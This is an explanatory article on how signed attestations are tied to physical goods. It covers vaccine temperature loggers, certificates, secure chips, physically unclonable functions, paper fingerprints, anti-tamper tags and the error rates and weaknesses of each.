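# Binding cryptographic attestations to the physical objects they describe

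## What a signed statement proves about an object, and what it leaves open

A cryptographic attestation is a signed statement that a device issues about itself or about something it has measured. For example, a temperature logger in a box of vaccine takes a reading about every ten minutes, adds the time and attaches a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a particular secret could have computed. At the clinic, a nurse's phone checks the signature and displays 4.1 °C at 14:20. Nobody without the secret could have produced or altered that line of text. But the signature covers only the text, and the nurse wants to know whether the vaccine in this box stayed cold. The binding is whatever makes the text true of this box and no other. The verifier, the person or system that receives an attestation and decides whether to believe it, has to look for the binding outside the cryptography.

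Freezing can irreversibly damage vaccines that contain aluminium salts, such as hepatitis B vaccine. Labels that show heat exposure have existed for decades, but Kumar, Lennon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using freeze-preventive cold boxes in rural Nepal* that nothing on the vial shows freezing. A health worker may have little besides the logger's reading to tell whether a vaccine has been frozen.

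Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Extending On-chain Trust to Off-chain*, built a signing logger for such boxes around a microcontroller that cost about $40. The logger had a thermometer, a GPS receiver and a light sensor, and they took darkness to mean the lid was closed. On a test shipment, it took 84 milliseconds on average to sense and process a reading, and another 130 to write the record to a blockchain, a kind of shared ledger.

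### Keys, certificates and chips

A digital signature uses a key pair, two linked numbers, one kept private and the other made public. The logger first reduces its message to a hash, a short digest of fixed length. Hackman (2018) hashed the abstract of *Potential applications of Distributed Ledger Technology to the Defence Support Network*, a thesis on military supply, with and without the final full stop, and got two completely different digests. The logger computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check it. If someone then changes 4.1 to 9.1 in the message, the check fails.

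The public key is just a number, so the verifier needs a way to connect it with a particular logger. A certificate provides this link. It is a further signed statement, in which the manufacturer or another authority states that the public key belongs to the logger with a given serial number. The private key must stay secret, so many devices keep it in a secure element, a small chip that stores the key and signs with it without revealing it. Liu and colleagues used a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor, for the same purpose.

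A chip can also attest to its own key. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the challenge, and gets back a signed statement that ties the challenge to the public key. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), which describes a protocol for signing documents, writes the tie as H(c ‖ H(pk)), where c is the challenge, pk the public key and H the hash function. It proves that an attacker's chance of passing off a key from outside a genuine chip, or of reusing an old statement, is at most the chance of breaking the attestation scheme plus the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The result links the key to genuine hardware, but not to a box of vaccine or, as the paper adds, to a natural person.

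A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a physical structure whose random manufacturing variation gives responses that are hard to copy. Examples are the tangle of fibres in a sheet of paper and tiny timing differences between circuits. This variation identifies the object, so the identity doesn't come from a stored number. Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024) describe the routine in *SoK*, a review of paper-based identifiers. Someone scans the surface, stores its features as a reference, and compares every later scan with that reference. The first scan is called enrolment, a word that also covers the first registration of a chip's public key.

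Keys, secure elements, physical unclonable functions (PUFs) and trusted execution environment (TEE) attestation each prove less than a buyer might assume. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) examines them for networks that pay people to run antennas, storage and similar equipment. Control of a key does not prove that the key belongs to a separate device, so one machine can register many identities and collect a reward for each. A secure element binds a key to "a container, not to the whole device". A PUF identifies a piece of hardware but gives no evidence of its location or the software it runs. TEE attestation covers the software, provided the verifier trusts the vendor's keys, but does not prove the location.

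### Seven facts behind one reading

For the nurse's 4.1 °C to mean anything about the vaccine, all of these have to be true at once:

1. The private key exists only in the logger's chip.
2. That chip is the one somebody enrolled for this shipment.
3. The logger has stayed in this box, with these vials.
4. The box is where the record puts it.
5. The reading is fresh.
6. The sensor measures the temperature of the vaccine.
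7. The first record, which linked logger, box and batch, was true.

Any of these conditions can fail while the signature stays valid. For example, anyone with a copy of the key can produce valid signatures. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers recovered a 128-bit key from a chip in the same family as theirs by measuring its power use. They estimate that such an attack takes 100 to 300 seconds, so they propose distrusting any logger that stays offline longer than that. The estimate comes from the published running time of one algorithm, not from a timed attack, and the limit does not protect against someone who copied the key before the journey began.

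Enrolment failures are harder to notice. A manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to one of its loggers, but the manufacturer may have sold a hundred thousand. A verifier who checks only the certificate will accept a valid reading from a logger in somebody else's refrigerator. The survey's problem of one machine with many identities also applies here, because a single logger enrolled under five serial numbers could supply cold readings for five boxes.

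The Nepal trial shows how little a logger's data reveal about what the logger was attached to. Kumar and colleagues put loggers of one model at the top and bottom of the vaccine compartment and a third on the outside handle, to record the surrounding air. Only someone's note of which logger went where shows where each file was recorded. During the trial's first phase, the new boxes carried no usable vaccine, only vials marked with a cross or, in case of shortage, glass vials of water. The researchers labelled everything properly, but nothing in a temperature file distinguishes water from vaccine. Moving a genuine tag or logger to an object it was not issued for is usually called tag transfer.

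Location has the same weakness. The logger that Liu and colleagues built compares its GPS position with a list of checkpoints, and the box counts as on route if it is within a set distance of the nearest one. But the receiver calculates its position from external radio signals, and the chip will also sign a position calculated from imitation signals. A location that somebody types in is weaker still. *GECKO* (2025), a paper on tying web domains to physical places, notes that without a verifying authority, only the domain's owner vouches for the claim. Even a prompt answer from the right logger may have been passed along by an intermediary from another place, which is called a relay attack.

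A valid signature also doesn't show that a reading is current. A 4 °C reading signed on Monday still verifies on Friday, even if the box spent Wednesday on a hot loading dock. A fresh challenge solves this if the verifier can query the logger and wait for a reply. If the logger reports on its own schedule, the signed message has to include a trustworthy time, which is easy to leave out. In Liu and colleagues' pseudocode, the publicly checkable signature on a routine record covers the sensor values but not the time stamp, which is sent under separate encryption to the server that posts the record. Someone who reads the ledger later therefore has to trust that server for the time of a routine reading. Alarm messages in the same scheme do carry a signed time.

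A signature on a temperature reading also leaves open whether the sensor measured the temperature of the object. Chojnacky, Miller and Strouse (2012), in *Data Logger Thermometers for Vaccine Temperature Monitoring*, tested seven logger models in a refrigerator at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their reference was a calibrated thermocouple in a bottle of glycol, which warms and cools much as vaccine in a vial does. All five loggers with a probe in the glycol stayed within the manufacturer's stated accuracy, but three of the five sensors that measured the air did not. One of the two models with both kinds of sensor had a stated accuracy of 0.5 °C. Its probe differed from the reference by at most 0.3 °C, and its built-in air sensor by up to 0.9 °C. The air sensor was working, since it read melting ice correctly to within 0.2 °C, but it was "measuring the wrong parameter",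 air temperature instead of vaccine temperature. Had that logger signed its data, the same key would have signed both sets of readings.

Poor placement can make a reading as misleading as poor design can. A logger placed against an ice pack records the temperature of the pack, not of the vials. *Temperature Monitoring Equipment*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calls for placing the probe in the middle of the storage unit, surrounded by vaccine, because a device near a wall, vent or door may read colder or warmer than the vaccine. It also calls for calibration tests every two to three years, since sensors drift. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) makes the same point about signed photographs and video, saying that a secure signing system must account for the inputs to the protected area as well as the key inside it. All of these errors can happen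 by accident, but someone who wants a false reading can create the same conditions on purpose.

Later records depend on the first one, which is often the least protected. *Blockchain platform for COVID-19 vaccine supply management* (2021) describes a ledger on which companies register freezers and vaccine lots and then assign each lot to a freezer. The check on whether a lot has stayed within its temperature rules depends on that assignment. If a packer picks the wrong lot from the list, every later reading will be authentic and on time but recorded against the wrong lot.

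### Forging a statement and moving a genuine one

To forge a statement, an attacker has to produce a valid signature that the enrolled device never made. That requires a stolen key or a break in the mathematics, and proofs like the one above limit the second. An attacker can also move a valid statement, leaving it unaltered but pairing it with a different object. For example, a logger moved from a warm box to a cold one keeps producing true, correctly signed readings, but they now describe the cold box. A longer key doesn't prevent this, because the signatures are already valid.

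Moving is also the easier of the two. Chang, Iakovou and Shi (2019), in *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade*, observe that people can easily copy or transfer serial numbers without leaving a trace on a blockchain. Hackman gives the example of a circuit board whose serial number is recorded in a ledger that nobody can alter. Anyone who can counterfeit the board can presumably counterfeit the number too. Nakra and colleagues add that a mobile phone is enough to duplicate ordinary bar codes and QR codes.

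A certificate can be separated from its object by accident. Hackman describes how this happens to the paper certificates for military parts as the parts move between stores, repair shops and calibrators. In the best case, the part then sits in quarantine until someone finds a certificate. In the worst case, a unit uses it for something it was never designed to do.

### How the doubts combine

If the first record is true and each of the other six facts independently holds with probability 0.98, the chance that all six hold is 0.98⁶, or about 0.89. Out of 1,000 boxes with valid signatures, about 114 would have at least one fact wrong. If the first record also has an independent 0.98 probability of being true, the chance that all seven hold is about 0.87.

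The 0.98 is only an illustration, and independence is the shakier assumption. In the Nepal trial, the cold chain handlers packed the boxes, managed the main temperature loggers and kept the logbook of faults, while separate monitors downloaded the readings. A handler who wanted to cheat could have interfered with the logger's attachment, its placement and the written record together, so that the logbook matched the logger's readings, though nothing suggests that any handler did.

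This sort of dependence can make the overall probability look better. Suppose 20 boxes in 1,000 come from a dishonest supplier who controls all six facts and falsifies every one, and the other 980 are sound. Each fact still holds with probability 0.98, but so do all six together. The faults are harder to detect, however. If faults were independent, about 114 boxes would be bad, and about 108 of those would have exactly one false fact, which the five true ones might help to expose. In the dishonest supplier's 20 boxes, the records all agree. The 0.98 average is also misleading, because the probability for that supplier's boxes is zero. And a cheat needs only one of the facts to fail, and can choose the easiest to falsify.

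Who performs each check matters, perhaps more than the number of checks. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* lists bribed witnesses and compromised manufacturers among the main threats, and recommends using diverse witnesses chosen at random.

### The digital-physical gap, and what a ledger adds

Writers on supply chains encountered this problem when they tried to track goods on blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger of which many parties hold copies. Each block of entries contains a hash of the block before it, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the chain. Wüst and Gervais, in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, describe an "inherent problem of the interface between the digital and the physical world" in supply chains, because a person, or a machine under one party's control, has to register that the goods arrived. Hackman calls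 this the "digital-physical gap". *Blockchain for Cities* (2018) calls it the "physical-cyber-chain interface problem" and divides it into turning the asset into data and getting the data onto the chain. Chang and colleagues write about binding the physical and the digital, and Nakra and colleagues write about a trusted "cyber-physical link".

Papers that acknowledge the gap between a signed statement and the object it describes often avoid addressing it. *Synchronic Web Digital Identity* (2025) defines "physical binding" as the process by which a verifier connects a digital identity to a real-world entity, then treats it as largely separate from the paper's subject. Liu and colleagues describe a "trust gap", but they define a truthful record as one that comes from a tamper-proof system and leave physical damage to the chip out of scope. By that definition, a reading from a tamper-proof temperature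 logger resting against an ice pack is truthful, even if it doesn't reflect the temperature of the goods.

A digital coin has almost no gap between record and asset, because the ledger entry is the asset. For physical goods, the ledger holds what *TrustChain* (2019) calls "digital observations of physical events", and sensors can fail or be attacked. Hackman considers a ledger shared by car makers, dealers and scrap merchants. If the maker enters a wrong vehicle number, nobody can detect the error from the ledger alone, so someone has to read the number on the car. A scrap merchant can mark two cars as destroyed and weld their halves into a third. According to *Secure Blockchain-Based Supply Chain Management with Verifiable Digital Twins* (2021), the "Achilles' heel" of such systems is that the entries can match every expectation and still have no connection with the goods.

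A ledger does protect entries once they are made. Chang and colleagues recount how drug traffickers had access to the systems of the port of Antwerp for more than two years, deleted information and created "ghost containers". If shippers and customs had held their own copies of the record, deleting entries unnoticed would have been much harder, but an authorised user could still have entered a container that did not exist. Signed entries also show who vouched for what. In Hackman's example, a calibrator signs the entry for a submarine's depth gauge, so if the gauge later proves faulty, there is no dispute about who signed.

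Much of this is available without a blockchain. *Blockchain applications in Supply Chain Management* (2018), a blog post that discusses Wüst and Gervais, suggests that parties who trust whoever writes the entries could simply copy an append-only record to several places. Nakra and colleagues note that conventional databases are faster, handling tens of thousands of operations a second, and that blockchains appeal mainly where companies cannot agree on one trusted operator.

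Hackman concedes that, philosophically, nobody can close the gap, since a buyer can never be certain that the original manufacturer produces what it claims to. In the thesis, Hackman still considers the gap bridgeable in practice, with seals that contain a random pattern of bubbles or with PUFs in the circuits themselves. Such devices help distinguish one object from another, but they would have done little about the rabies vaccine made by the Chinese producer Changchun Changsheng, a case that Liu and colleagues cite. The online data did not match the product, and more than 250,000 doses fell outside production standards. The drug regulator discovered this through a surprise inspection.

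## Choosing what identifies the object: an attached chip or its own structure

Before attaching or registering anything, whoever sets up a binding has to choose what will identify the object. The usual options are a number printed on the object, an attached chip that holds a secret key, and the object's own microscopic structure. They differ in price, in how hard they are to copy, and in how easily a cheat can separate them from the object.

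### Price and separability

A printed serial number or QR code costs almost nothing and any phone can read it, but it protects the least because it is easy to copy. *Nano-Resolution Visual Identifiers Enable Secure Monitoring in Next-Generation Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who copies a courier's shipping label and uses it to send a hazardous item.

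Copy detection patterns are fine printed patterns that make copying harder because they lose detail whenever somebody scans and reprints them. They are cheap, and *Assessing the Viability of Synthetic Physical Copy Detection Patterns* (2024) compares how well mobile phones and a flatbed scanner can authenticate them. But Nakra and colleagues warn that generative machine learning can defeat the patterns, and they put the error rates of printed codes and radio tags at roughly 1% to 10%, too high for a large supply chain. *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns* (2026) uses a generative model to verify patterns. The model predicts which printer produced a pattern, and the verifier accepts the pattern only if that is the genuine printer. The error rate, averaged over false rejections and false acceptances, was 2.3%. One of the older methods in the comparison rejected 12.5%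 of the genuine patterns from one printer.

A chip with a secret key is harder to copy, because a counterfeiter who records everything it transmits still can't sign the next challenge. The buyer pays for the chip, a reader and protection of the key. Toreini, Shahandashti and Hao (2017), in *Texture to the Rescue*, point out that tamper resistance can significantly raise the cost of a document such as a passport. Nakra and colleagues say that radio tags with built-in cryptography are often expensive and bulky. The chip is also separate from the object it identifies, so a counterfeiter can still transfer it to another object.

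Identifying an object by its own structure requires no tag, but somebody has to photograph or scan every object at enrolment, and every verifier needs a suitable reader. There is nothing to peel off if the structure belongs to the thing the buyer cares about, but often it belongs to something else. Nakra and colleagues work through three supply chains that rely on the fingerprint of paper, and in each the paper is packaging: an envelope around an artwork, a cardboard box of expensive sneakers and a box around circuit boards. The check can show that the sneaker box is the enrolled one, but not that the sneakers inside are the ones the maker packed.

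In *Verifying Artifact Authenticity with Unclonable Optical Tags*, Arenas, Lenzini and colleagues say that few objects have a usable fingerprint of their own, and that those fingerprints are specific to the object. They propose varnishing objects with a material that has a random optical pattern, which a microscope and camera can read. Their security argument depends partly on how the varnish is fastened, because it assumes that nobody can separate the varnish from the object without ruining the pattern.

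### From a sheet of paper to 2,048 bits

Researchers have studied paper more than any other material. Its fibres tangle at random when the wet pulp settles on a wire mesh, and no mill controls how. Toreini and colleagues read the tangle by shining light through the sheet:

1. They print a box of 37 by 57 mm on the sheet, lay the sheet on an overhead projector and photograph the box with an off-the-shelf camera.
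2. Software finds the box, corrects for shift and rotation, and marks the pixels to ignore, such as printed lines and pen strokes.
3. A Gabor filter measures how the brightness around each point varies at one chosen coarseness and in one chosen direction. The result at each point is a complex number, a + bi.
4. The software keeps a grid of 32 × 32 points and records two bits for each, according to whether a and b are positive or negative. That makes 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 bits.

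Two photographs of the same sheet never give exactly the same code, so the verifier counts disagreements. If f₁ and f₂ are the two codes, and m₁ and m₂ mark their usable bits, the distance between them is

HD = ‖(f₁ ⊕ f₂) ∩ m₁ ∩ m₂‖ / ‖m₁ ∩ m₂‖

which is the share of usable bits that differ. Codes from unrelated sheets should disagree on about half their bits, like two series of coin tosses.

For the main test, Toreini and colleagues took ten photographs of each of 100 sheets from a single pack and compared all 1,000 photographs with one another. Photographs of the same sheet differed on 5.6% of bits on average and 24% at most, while photographs of different sheets differed on at least 42%. With the threshold set at 40%, the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both zero.

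That is a good result, but 100 sheets are too few to demonstrate an error rate of one in a million. They form only 4,950 different pairs, and by a common rule of thumb, seeing no errors in 4,950 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. To estimate smaller rates, Toreini and colleagues calculate how many independent coin tosses would produce the spread they observed, using N = μ(1 − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between different sheets. The result is 807 tosses, and a model with that many gives a false acceptance rate of about five in a billion at the 40% threshold. This figure comes from the far tail of a fitted curve, where there are no data. Nakra and colleagues quote rates from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a method that estimates the slopes of the paper surface from several images. Those rates are too low to have been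 measured by counting errors.

The rates are also for other sheets from the pack, not forgeries. Toreini and colleagues assume that nobody can make a second sheet with the same texture, and that the camera is photographing real paper. The second assumption may be weaker because, according to Nakra and colleagues, an attacker with images of a genuine surface could submit them to the system in place of a fresh photograph.

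### Getting a stable key from a noisy reading

A verifier who measures the distance between a new reading and the reference code has to store that code, and anyone who steals it could replay it. Storing only a hash would hide the code, but one wrong bit in a reading produces a different hash. Škorić, Tuyls and Ophey note in *Robust Key Extraction from Physical Uncloneable Functions* that every reading of a PUF contains noise. At enrolment, designers therefore record helper data, public information used to correct later readings.

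For example, suppose three bits of the fingerprint are 101, and the secret is a single 1, written three times as 111. The helper data, 010, mark where the two differ. Later, a reader measures the fingerprint as 100, with the last bit wrong. Flipping the middle bit, which the helper data mark, gives 110, and a majority vote recovers the 1. If the fingerprint bits are random, someone who sees only 010 can't tell whether the secret was 1 or 0.

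Arenas and colleagues use a much stronger version called a robust fuzzy extractor. At enrolment, it turns a measurement ω into a secret R and helper data P. At the check, it uses P to turn a new measurement ω′ into a secret R′. The two secrets match only if ω and ω′ are within a set distance δ of each other, and the verifier compares hashes of the secrets, so neither secret has to be revealed. The extractor also detects deliberate changes to the helper data. Someone still has to choose δ, and a larger value tolerates scratches and poor cameras but also accepts more wrong objects.

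### Tokens and tags made to be random

Toreini and colleagues trace the study of PUFs to 2002, when a group at the MIT Media Lab published an optical version, a token 10 mm square and 2.5 mm thick made from about a cent's worth of epoxy and glass beads. A laser shining through the token produces speckle, a pattern of light and dark spots that depends on where the beads sit. The group filtered an image of the speckle into 2,400 bits. Turning the token slightly gives a practically unrelated pattern, so the angle can serve as a challenge and the bits as the response.

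The group made four tokens and read each at 144 angles, for 576 codes. Unrelated codes differed on half their bits on average. Repeat readings after routine handling differed on a quarter of their bits, far more than the photographs of paper did. At the best threshold, 41%, the fitted curves give a false rejection rate of about 1% and imply a false acceptance rate of about 0.3%. Combining several angles lowers both. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide and about a millimetre deep changed 46% of the bits, enough for rejection. But four tokens is a very small sample, and about a quarter of the comparisons between unrelated codes must have been between two angles of the same token.

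Newer tags are easier to read. *Covert Optical Fingerprints Within Overt Structural Colors via Cascaded Cavity Resonances* describes one that combines a random scattering pattern with visible alignment marks. Software uses the marks to correct position and rotation, then reduces the pattern to black and white and compares it with the stored version. The researchers tested 500 randomly selected patterns, each from an area a tenth of a millimetre across on a two-inch wafer. Zhang, Creamer and colleagues (2025), in *Bright and stable anti-counterfeiting devices with independent stochastic processes*, caution that a tag may provide significantly fewer codes in practice than in theory. They combine several random processes in one tag because attackers can break tags that depend on a single process.

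An unmodified electronic part can also be fingerprinted. Khalilian, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization-Resolved Device Fingerprinting*, photographed the markings on four nominally identical chips through a rotating polariser, a filter that passes only light vibrating in one direction. The chips needed no power. In red light, measuring polarisation as well as brightness cut the equal error rate, the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, from 3.1% to 0.5%.

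Khalilian and colleagues imaged each chip in a single session, without removing it from its mount. When they shrank the images to eight pixels, too coarse to show surface texture, a simple classifier still identified the chips with 79% to 100% accuracy. Differences in lighting and mounting were apparently enough to tell four chips apart. Near-perfect accuracy on a handful of objects is therefore weak evidence of a fingerprint, and a buyer should ask whether anyone removed the objects and measured them again on another day.

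### What the error rates mean in use

A false acceptance rate of one in a million sounds safe, and for a single comparison it is. If the box has a serial number, the verifier looks up one record and makes one comparison. Without a number, the verifier has to search the whole register. Toreini and colleagues give the chance of at least one false match among n records as

Pₙ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the false acceptance rate of one comparison. With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000,000, this is about 0.63. A box that nobody ever enrolled would match some record in about 63% of searches. To get that down to one in a million, p would have to be about 10⁻¹².

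Under the model for paper, the chance of a false match in a register of a million sheets is roughly 0.5% at the 40% threshold. Lowering the threshold to 32% makes false matches extremely rare in the model. But in a separate test, photographs of the same sheet before and after soaking differed on up to 36% of bits, so the stricter threshold would have rejected some genuine sheets. Keeping the printed number is a simpler solution because, although it may be trivial to copy, it tells the verifier which record to compare.

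Searching more efficiently saves time but does not reduce errors. Wang and colleagues tag products with dendrites, branching metal patterns that grow at random. They matched a new sample against 3,000 others in 0.282 seconds by examining in detail only the most similar records, which are also the most likely to produce a false match.

When fakes are rare, false rejections can also outnumber the fakes caught. Suppose 100,000 boxes arrive, 1% are fake, and the check has a false rejection rate of 2% and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. The check raises an alarm for 999 of the 1,000 fakes and 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine boxes, so only about a third of the 2,979 alarms are real. If one box in a thousand were fake, fewer than 5% of alarms would be real, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

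How much a second reading of every rejected box helps depends on why the first reading failed. If the errors in the two readings were independent, only about 40 of the 1,980 genuine boxes would fail twice, and about 96% of the remaining alarms would be real. Errors caused by a shaky photograph could plausibly be independent, but a crushed box will probably fail every time.

### PUFs inside chips

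No two chips of the same design have exactly the same delays, and a silicon PUF turns those differences into bits. According to *Inkjet-Printed Physical Unclonable Functions For Secure Authentication*, commercial PUFs are typically circuits of this kind, which supply and store a chip's root keys.

The arbiter PUF is the textbook example. Two signals race through N stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether their paths cross or run parallel, and a circuit at the end outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response as

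r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N)

where wᵢ is the difference in delay at stage i, and xᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the challenge. A PUF with 64 stages has 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, but only 64 delay differences determine all the responses. Someone who records enough challenges and responses can fit a model and predict the rest. In a toy case with three delays, Fei and colleagues calculate that three known responses let an attacker guess a fourth correctly a little over 70% of the time.

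Designers responded with more complicated circuits, which combine several arbiter PUFs or use early results to steer later stages, but attackers kept breaking them. The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, was broken in 2020, and a heterogeneous feed-forward design from 2020 was broken in 2024. Fei and colleagues add that designs have often passed the standard randomness tests shortly before somebody modelled them, so passing those tests is little evidence that a design resists modelling.

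Fei and colleagues want to replace this contest with a calculation. They simulate more than a million PUFs of one design, group those that respond identically to the challenges an attacker has seen, and measure how far each group agrees on new challenges. Strong agreement makes the next response predictable, whatever learning method the attacker uses. Even one observed response shifted the odds on other responses by around 0.1 to 0.2 for a 64-stage arbiter PUF, and by 0.02 to 0.04 for a feed-forward design, where 0 is pure chance.

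This allows a fair comparison of designs, but the simulated circuits are ideal and the model's attacker never touches the chip. The calculation would not cover attacks that exploit responses that vary between readings, which Fei and colleagues themselves call particularly potent. Operators can also use simpler defences: they can use each challenge only once, as the MIT group proposed for its tokens, or limit how many queries anyone may make.

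Even a perfect PUF identifies only a chip, not the product around it, because the delays it measures come from a small piece of silicon. If someone removes the chip from a genuine temperature logger and solders it into another logger, the PUF still responds correctly. The sensor, the housing and the vaccine don't affect the response, so some designers build PUFs from a device's whole enclosure or make tags that check for their original glue.

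### Getting the key out of a secure chip

A conventional secure element stores its key, so an attacker who has the chip can try to extract it. By 2002, attackers had reverse-engineered secure processors that contained keys. Others leave the chip closed and measure side effects of its work, such as power use. Liu and colleagues cite the recovery of a 128-bit key by this method. Wang and colleagues list both cloning and such side-channel attacks among the weaknesses of radio tags.

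A chip can be made more tamper-resistant, at a higher price, or it can avoid storing a key at all. As Fei and colleagues describe, a PUF can derive its response from the circuit whenever the chip needs one, so there is no key in memory to read while the power is off. The key still exists while the chip is using it, so side effects of the computation may still reveal it. Researchers have also cloned certain types of electrical PUF.

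These attacks require having the chip and usually some skill, so they are worthwhile mainly when one key can be used in many fakes or when many devices share a key.

### Wear, readers and things without a surface

Identifying an object by its structure works only while that structure survives. Toreini and colleagues tested ten sheets of paper under each of several kinds of mistreatment. Scribbling, soaking and even ironing that left some sheets partly burnt caused no false rejections at the 40% threshold, but crumpling caused 3.2%. Nakra and colleagues note that tests like these have omitted heavy damage such as tearing and scratching, and that nobody has studied how to distinguish natural wear from sabotage. A verifier has to treat the two differently, because a worn label should be checked again, while deliberate scratches suggest that somebody wanted the check to fail.

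Purpose-made tags can be tougher. *Solvent-triggered reconfiguration of optical physical unclonable functions* combines a QR code with a microscopic PUF. The tag's pattern survived 100 tape pulls, 100 tight bends and half an hour of vibration, and came off only under ultrasound in a water bath. Someone can deliberately change the PUF with a solvent and leave the QR code readable, so a phone that reads only the QR code would miss the change.

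The reading device matters as much as the object. When Toreini and colleagues photographed ten sheets using reflected rather than transmitted light, two photographs of the same sheet could differ in 48% of their bits, while photographs of two different sheets could differ in only 44%, so no threshold could separate the two cases without errors. For the MIT token, a shift of 0.06 mm or a turn of about a tenth of a degree was enough to produce an unrelated code. Khalilian and colleagues found that enrolling a chip under blue light and checking it under red raised the equal error rate to at least 37%. Anyone who enrols objects for a ten-year service life must therefore keep a compatible reader available for ten years.

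There is little evidence that structural fingerprints work on solids other than paper, and few of the 31 methods that Nakra and colleagues classify extend the idea to fabric, metal or plastic. Liquids and loose powders have no lasting structure to measure, because the molecules or grains measured at enrolment have moved by the next reading. Only the vaccine's vial, label or box can therefore have a fingerprint of this kind. A manufacturer could mix a marker into a powder, but every spoonful would carry the same marker, so it could identify a batch at best. Powder diluted with chalk would also still carry the marker.

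## Fastening a tag, chip or seal to the object

When an identity belongs to a chip or label, it identifies the goods only while the chip or label stays attached to them. In tag transfer, someone moves the tag to another object without compromising its key, so a buyer has to specify and test the attachment as carefully as the key.

Tags are commonly made to tear when somebody peels them off. Ruonan Han, an engineer at MIT, had a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, a chip that responds to a nearby radio reader, on a car windscreen. The car wash that issued it had chosen fragile paper so that members couldn't pass the tag on. But fragile tags don't always break, and some damage can be repaired, so Han's group looked for a joint between tag and object that a radio reader could measure.

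### A tag that reads its own glue

*A Packageless Anti-Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub-THz Wave Scattering* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a light-powered chip of about 4 square millimetres. The glue that holds it to the object contains metal particles roughly 0.3 mm across, and nobody controls where they settle. A reader sends the chip a 263 GHz wave, whose wavelength of about a millimetre is short enough for the particles to scatter it. Slots in the chip direct the wave down into the glue, and other slots collect part of what comes back. The chip switches between 16 combinations of slots and directions, and the fingerprint is the signal strength that the reader records for each combination at a range of frequencies.

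The tag can be enrolled only after it is attached to the item. According to MIT News' *This tiny, tamper-proof ID tag can authenticate almost anything*, the vendor would then read the tag, store the reading in the cloud and compare later readings with it. If someone peels the tag off, the chip may still work, but the glue pattern changes, so the new reading should no longer match. Han limits this claim to cases where the counterfeiter destroys the glue interface.

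The published test didn't cover that condition. Lee and colleagues wired the chip to a circuit board and pressed its underside against glue samples on 3D-printed holders. On average, readings from different samples were 3.6 times as far apart as repeat readings of the same sample, or 5.5 times after averaging three readings. They then trained a neural network on 820 pairs of readings to judge whether both came from the same sample. It made one mistake on 153 new pairs, an accuracy of 99.34%.

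One mistake in 153 independent trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether the mistake was a false acceptance or a false rejection. The larger problem is that nobody peeled off a tag. Swapping the holders shows that the tag reader can distinguish two random glue patterns, but a buyer needs to know how much a single pattern changes when somebody carefully removes the tag and sticks it back down. Lee and colleagues say that practical use would need more data and more training.

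The reader has to be within about 4 cm of the tag and less than 10 degrees off its axis. That would suit a shop counter, but not a pallet of boxes passing through a gate. MIT News calls the tag cheap without giving a price, and the experiments used laboratory instruments as the reader, so the cost of equipping every verifier is unknown. The tag is also bound only to the surface under the glue, which on a vaccine vial is the glass.

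### A tag that has to match the device

An electronic product can help to check its own tag. Yang, Forte and Tehranipoor, in *ReSC*, propose such a scheme for routers, set-top boxes and other devices that need a network service. It works as follows:

1. At the factory, a trusted company reads the number of the RFID tag and the identity of the device's control chip, and stores the two as a pair in a central database. The chip's identity is a PUF, based on the pattern of zeros and ones that appears in its memory when it powers up.
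2. On the way to the customer, each authorised reader checks the previous reader's signature and adds its own to the tag. The signature covers a hash of the tag number, the reader number and the time.
3. When the customer plugs the device in, the control chip identifies itself to the database, reads the tag over a connection on the circuit board and sends its contents.
4. The server provides service only if the pair matches and the chain of signatures is complete.

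If someone moves the tag from a cheap router to an expensive one, the network won't serve the expensive router. It should also refuse to serve a device stolen from a warehouse, even with its own tag, because the signatures from the rest of the route are missing. This removes much of the reason to steal devices or swap tags.

However, a swap can go unnoticed until somebody connects the device in a shop or at home, because in the warehouse the devices are unplugged and a reader communicates only with the tag. The scheme also depends on a service that the owner wants and the operator can refuse, and a box of sneakers has no such service. Like any scheme that relies on a PUF in a chip, it identifies only the chip, not the rest of the device.

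Yang and colleagues built four prototype boards and took nine 128-bit identities from the memory of each. On average, the 36 identities differed from one another on 49.87% of their bits, where 50% is ideal. An ordinary tag reader made more than 50 reads a second at distances of up to 4 metres. The study left out sophisticated physical attacks and reliability, meaning whether a chip still produces the same identity when it is hot or several years old. An honest customer would lose the service if the chip's identity changed. They argued that the server catches swapped tags but did not test this experimentally.

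### Enclosures that sense their own opening

For a computer that holds valuable keys, the case can be the joint. Sensors inside detect an intrusion, and the device then erases its key or can no longer derive it. Without the key it can't sign, so breaking the joint also ends the attestations.

High-security modules usually use a conductive mesh and a battery to detect tampering. A circuit has to monitor the mesh at all times, including in transit, and if the battery runs out, the keys are lost. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues report in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* that manufacturers typically ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration might set off a false alarm.

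Their own cover needs no battery. It is a flexible circuit board, 14 cm square in the test version, that folds over the electronics and contains a mesh of fine electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken electrodes and measures 128 small differences in capacitance, the ability of neighbouring electrodes to hold charge. The circuit uses these differences as a PUF to derive the key that decrypts the device's data.

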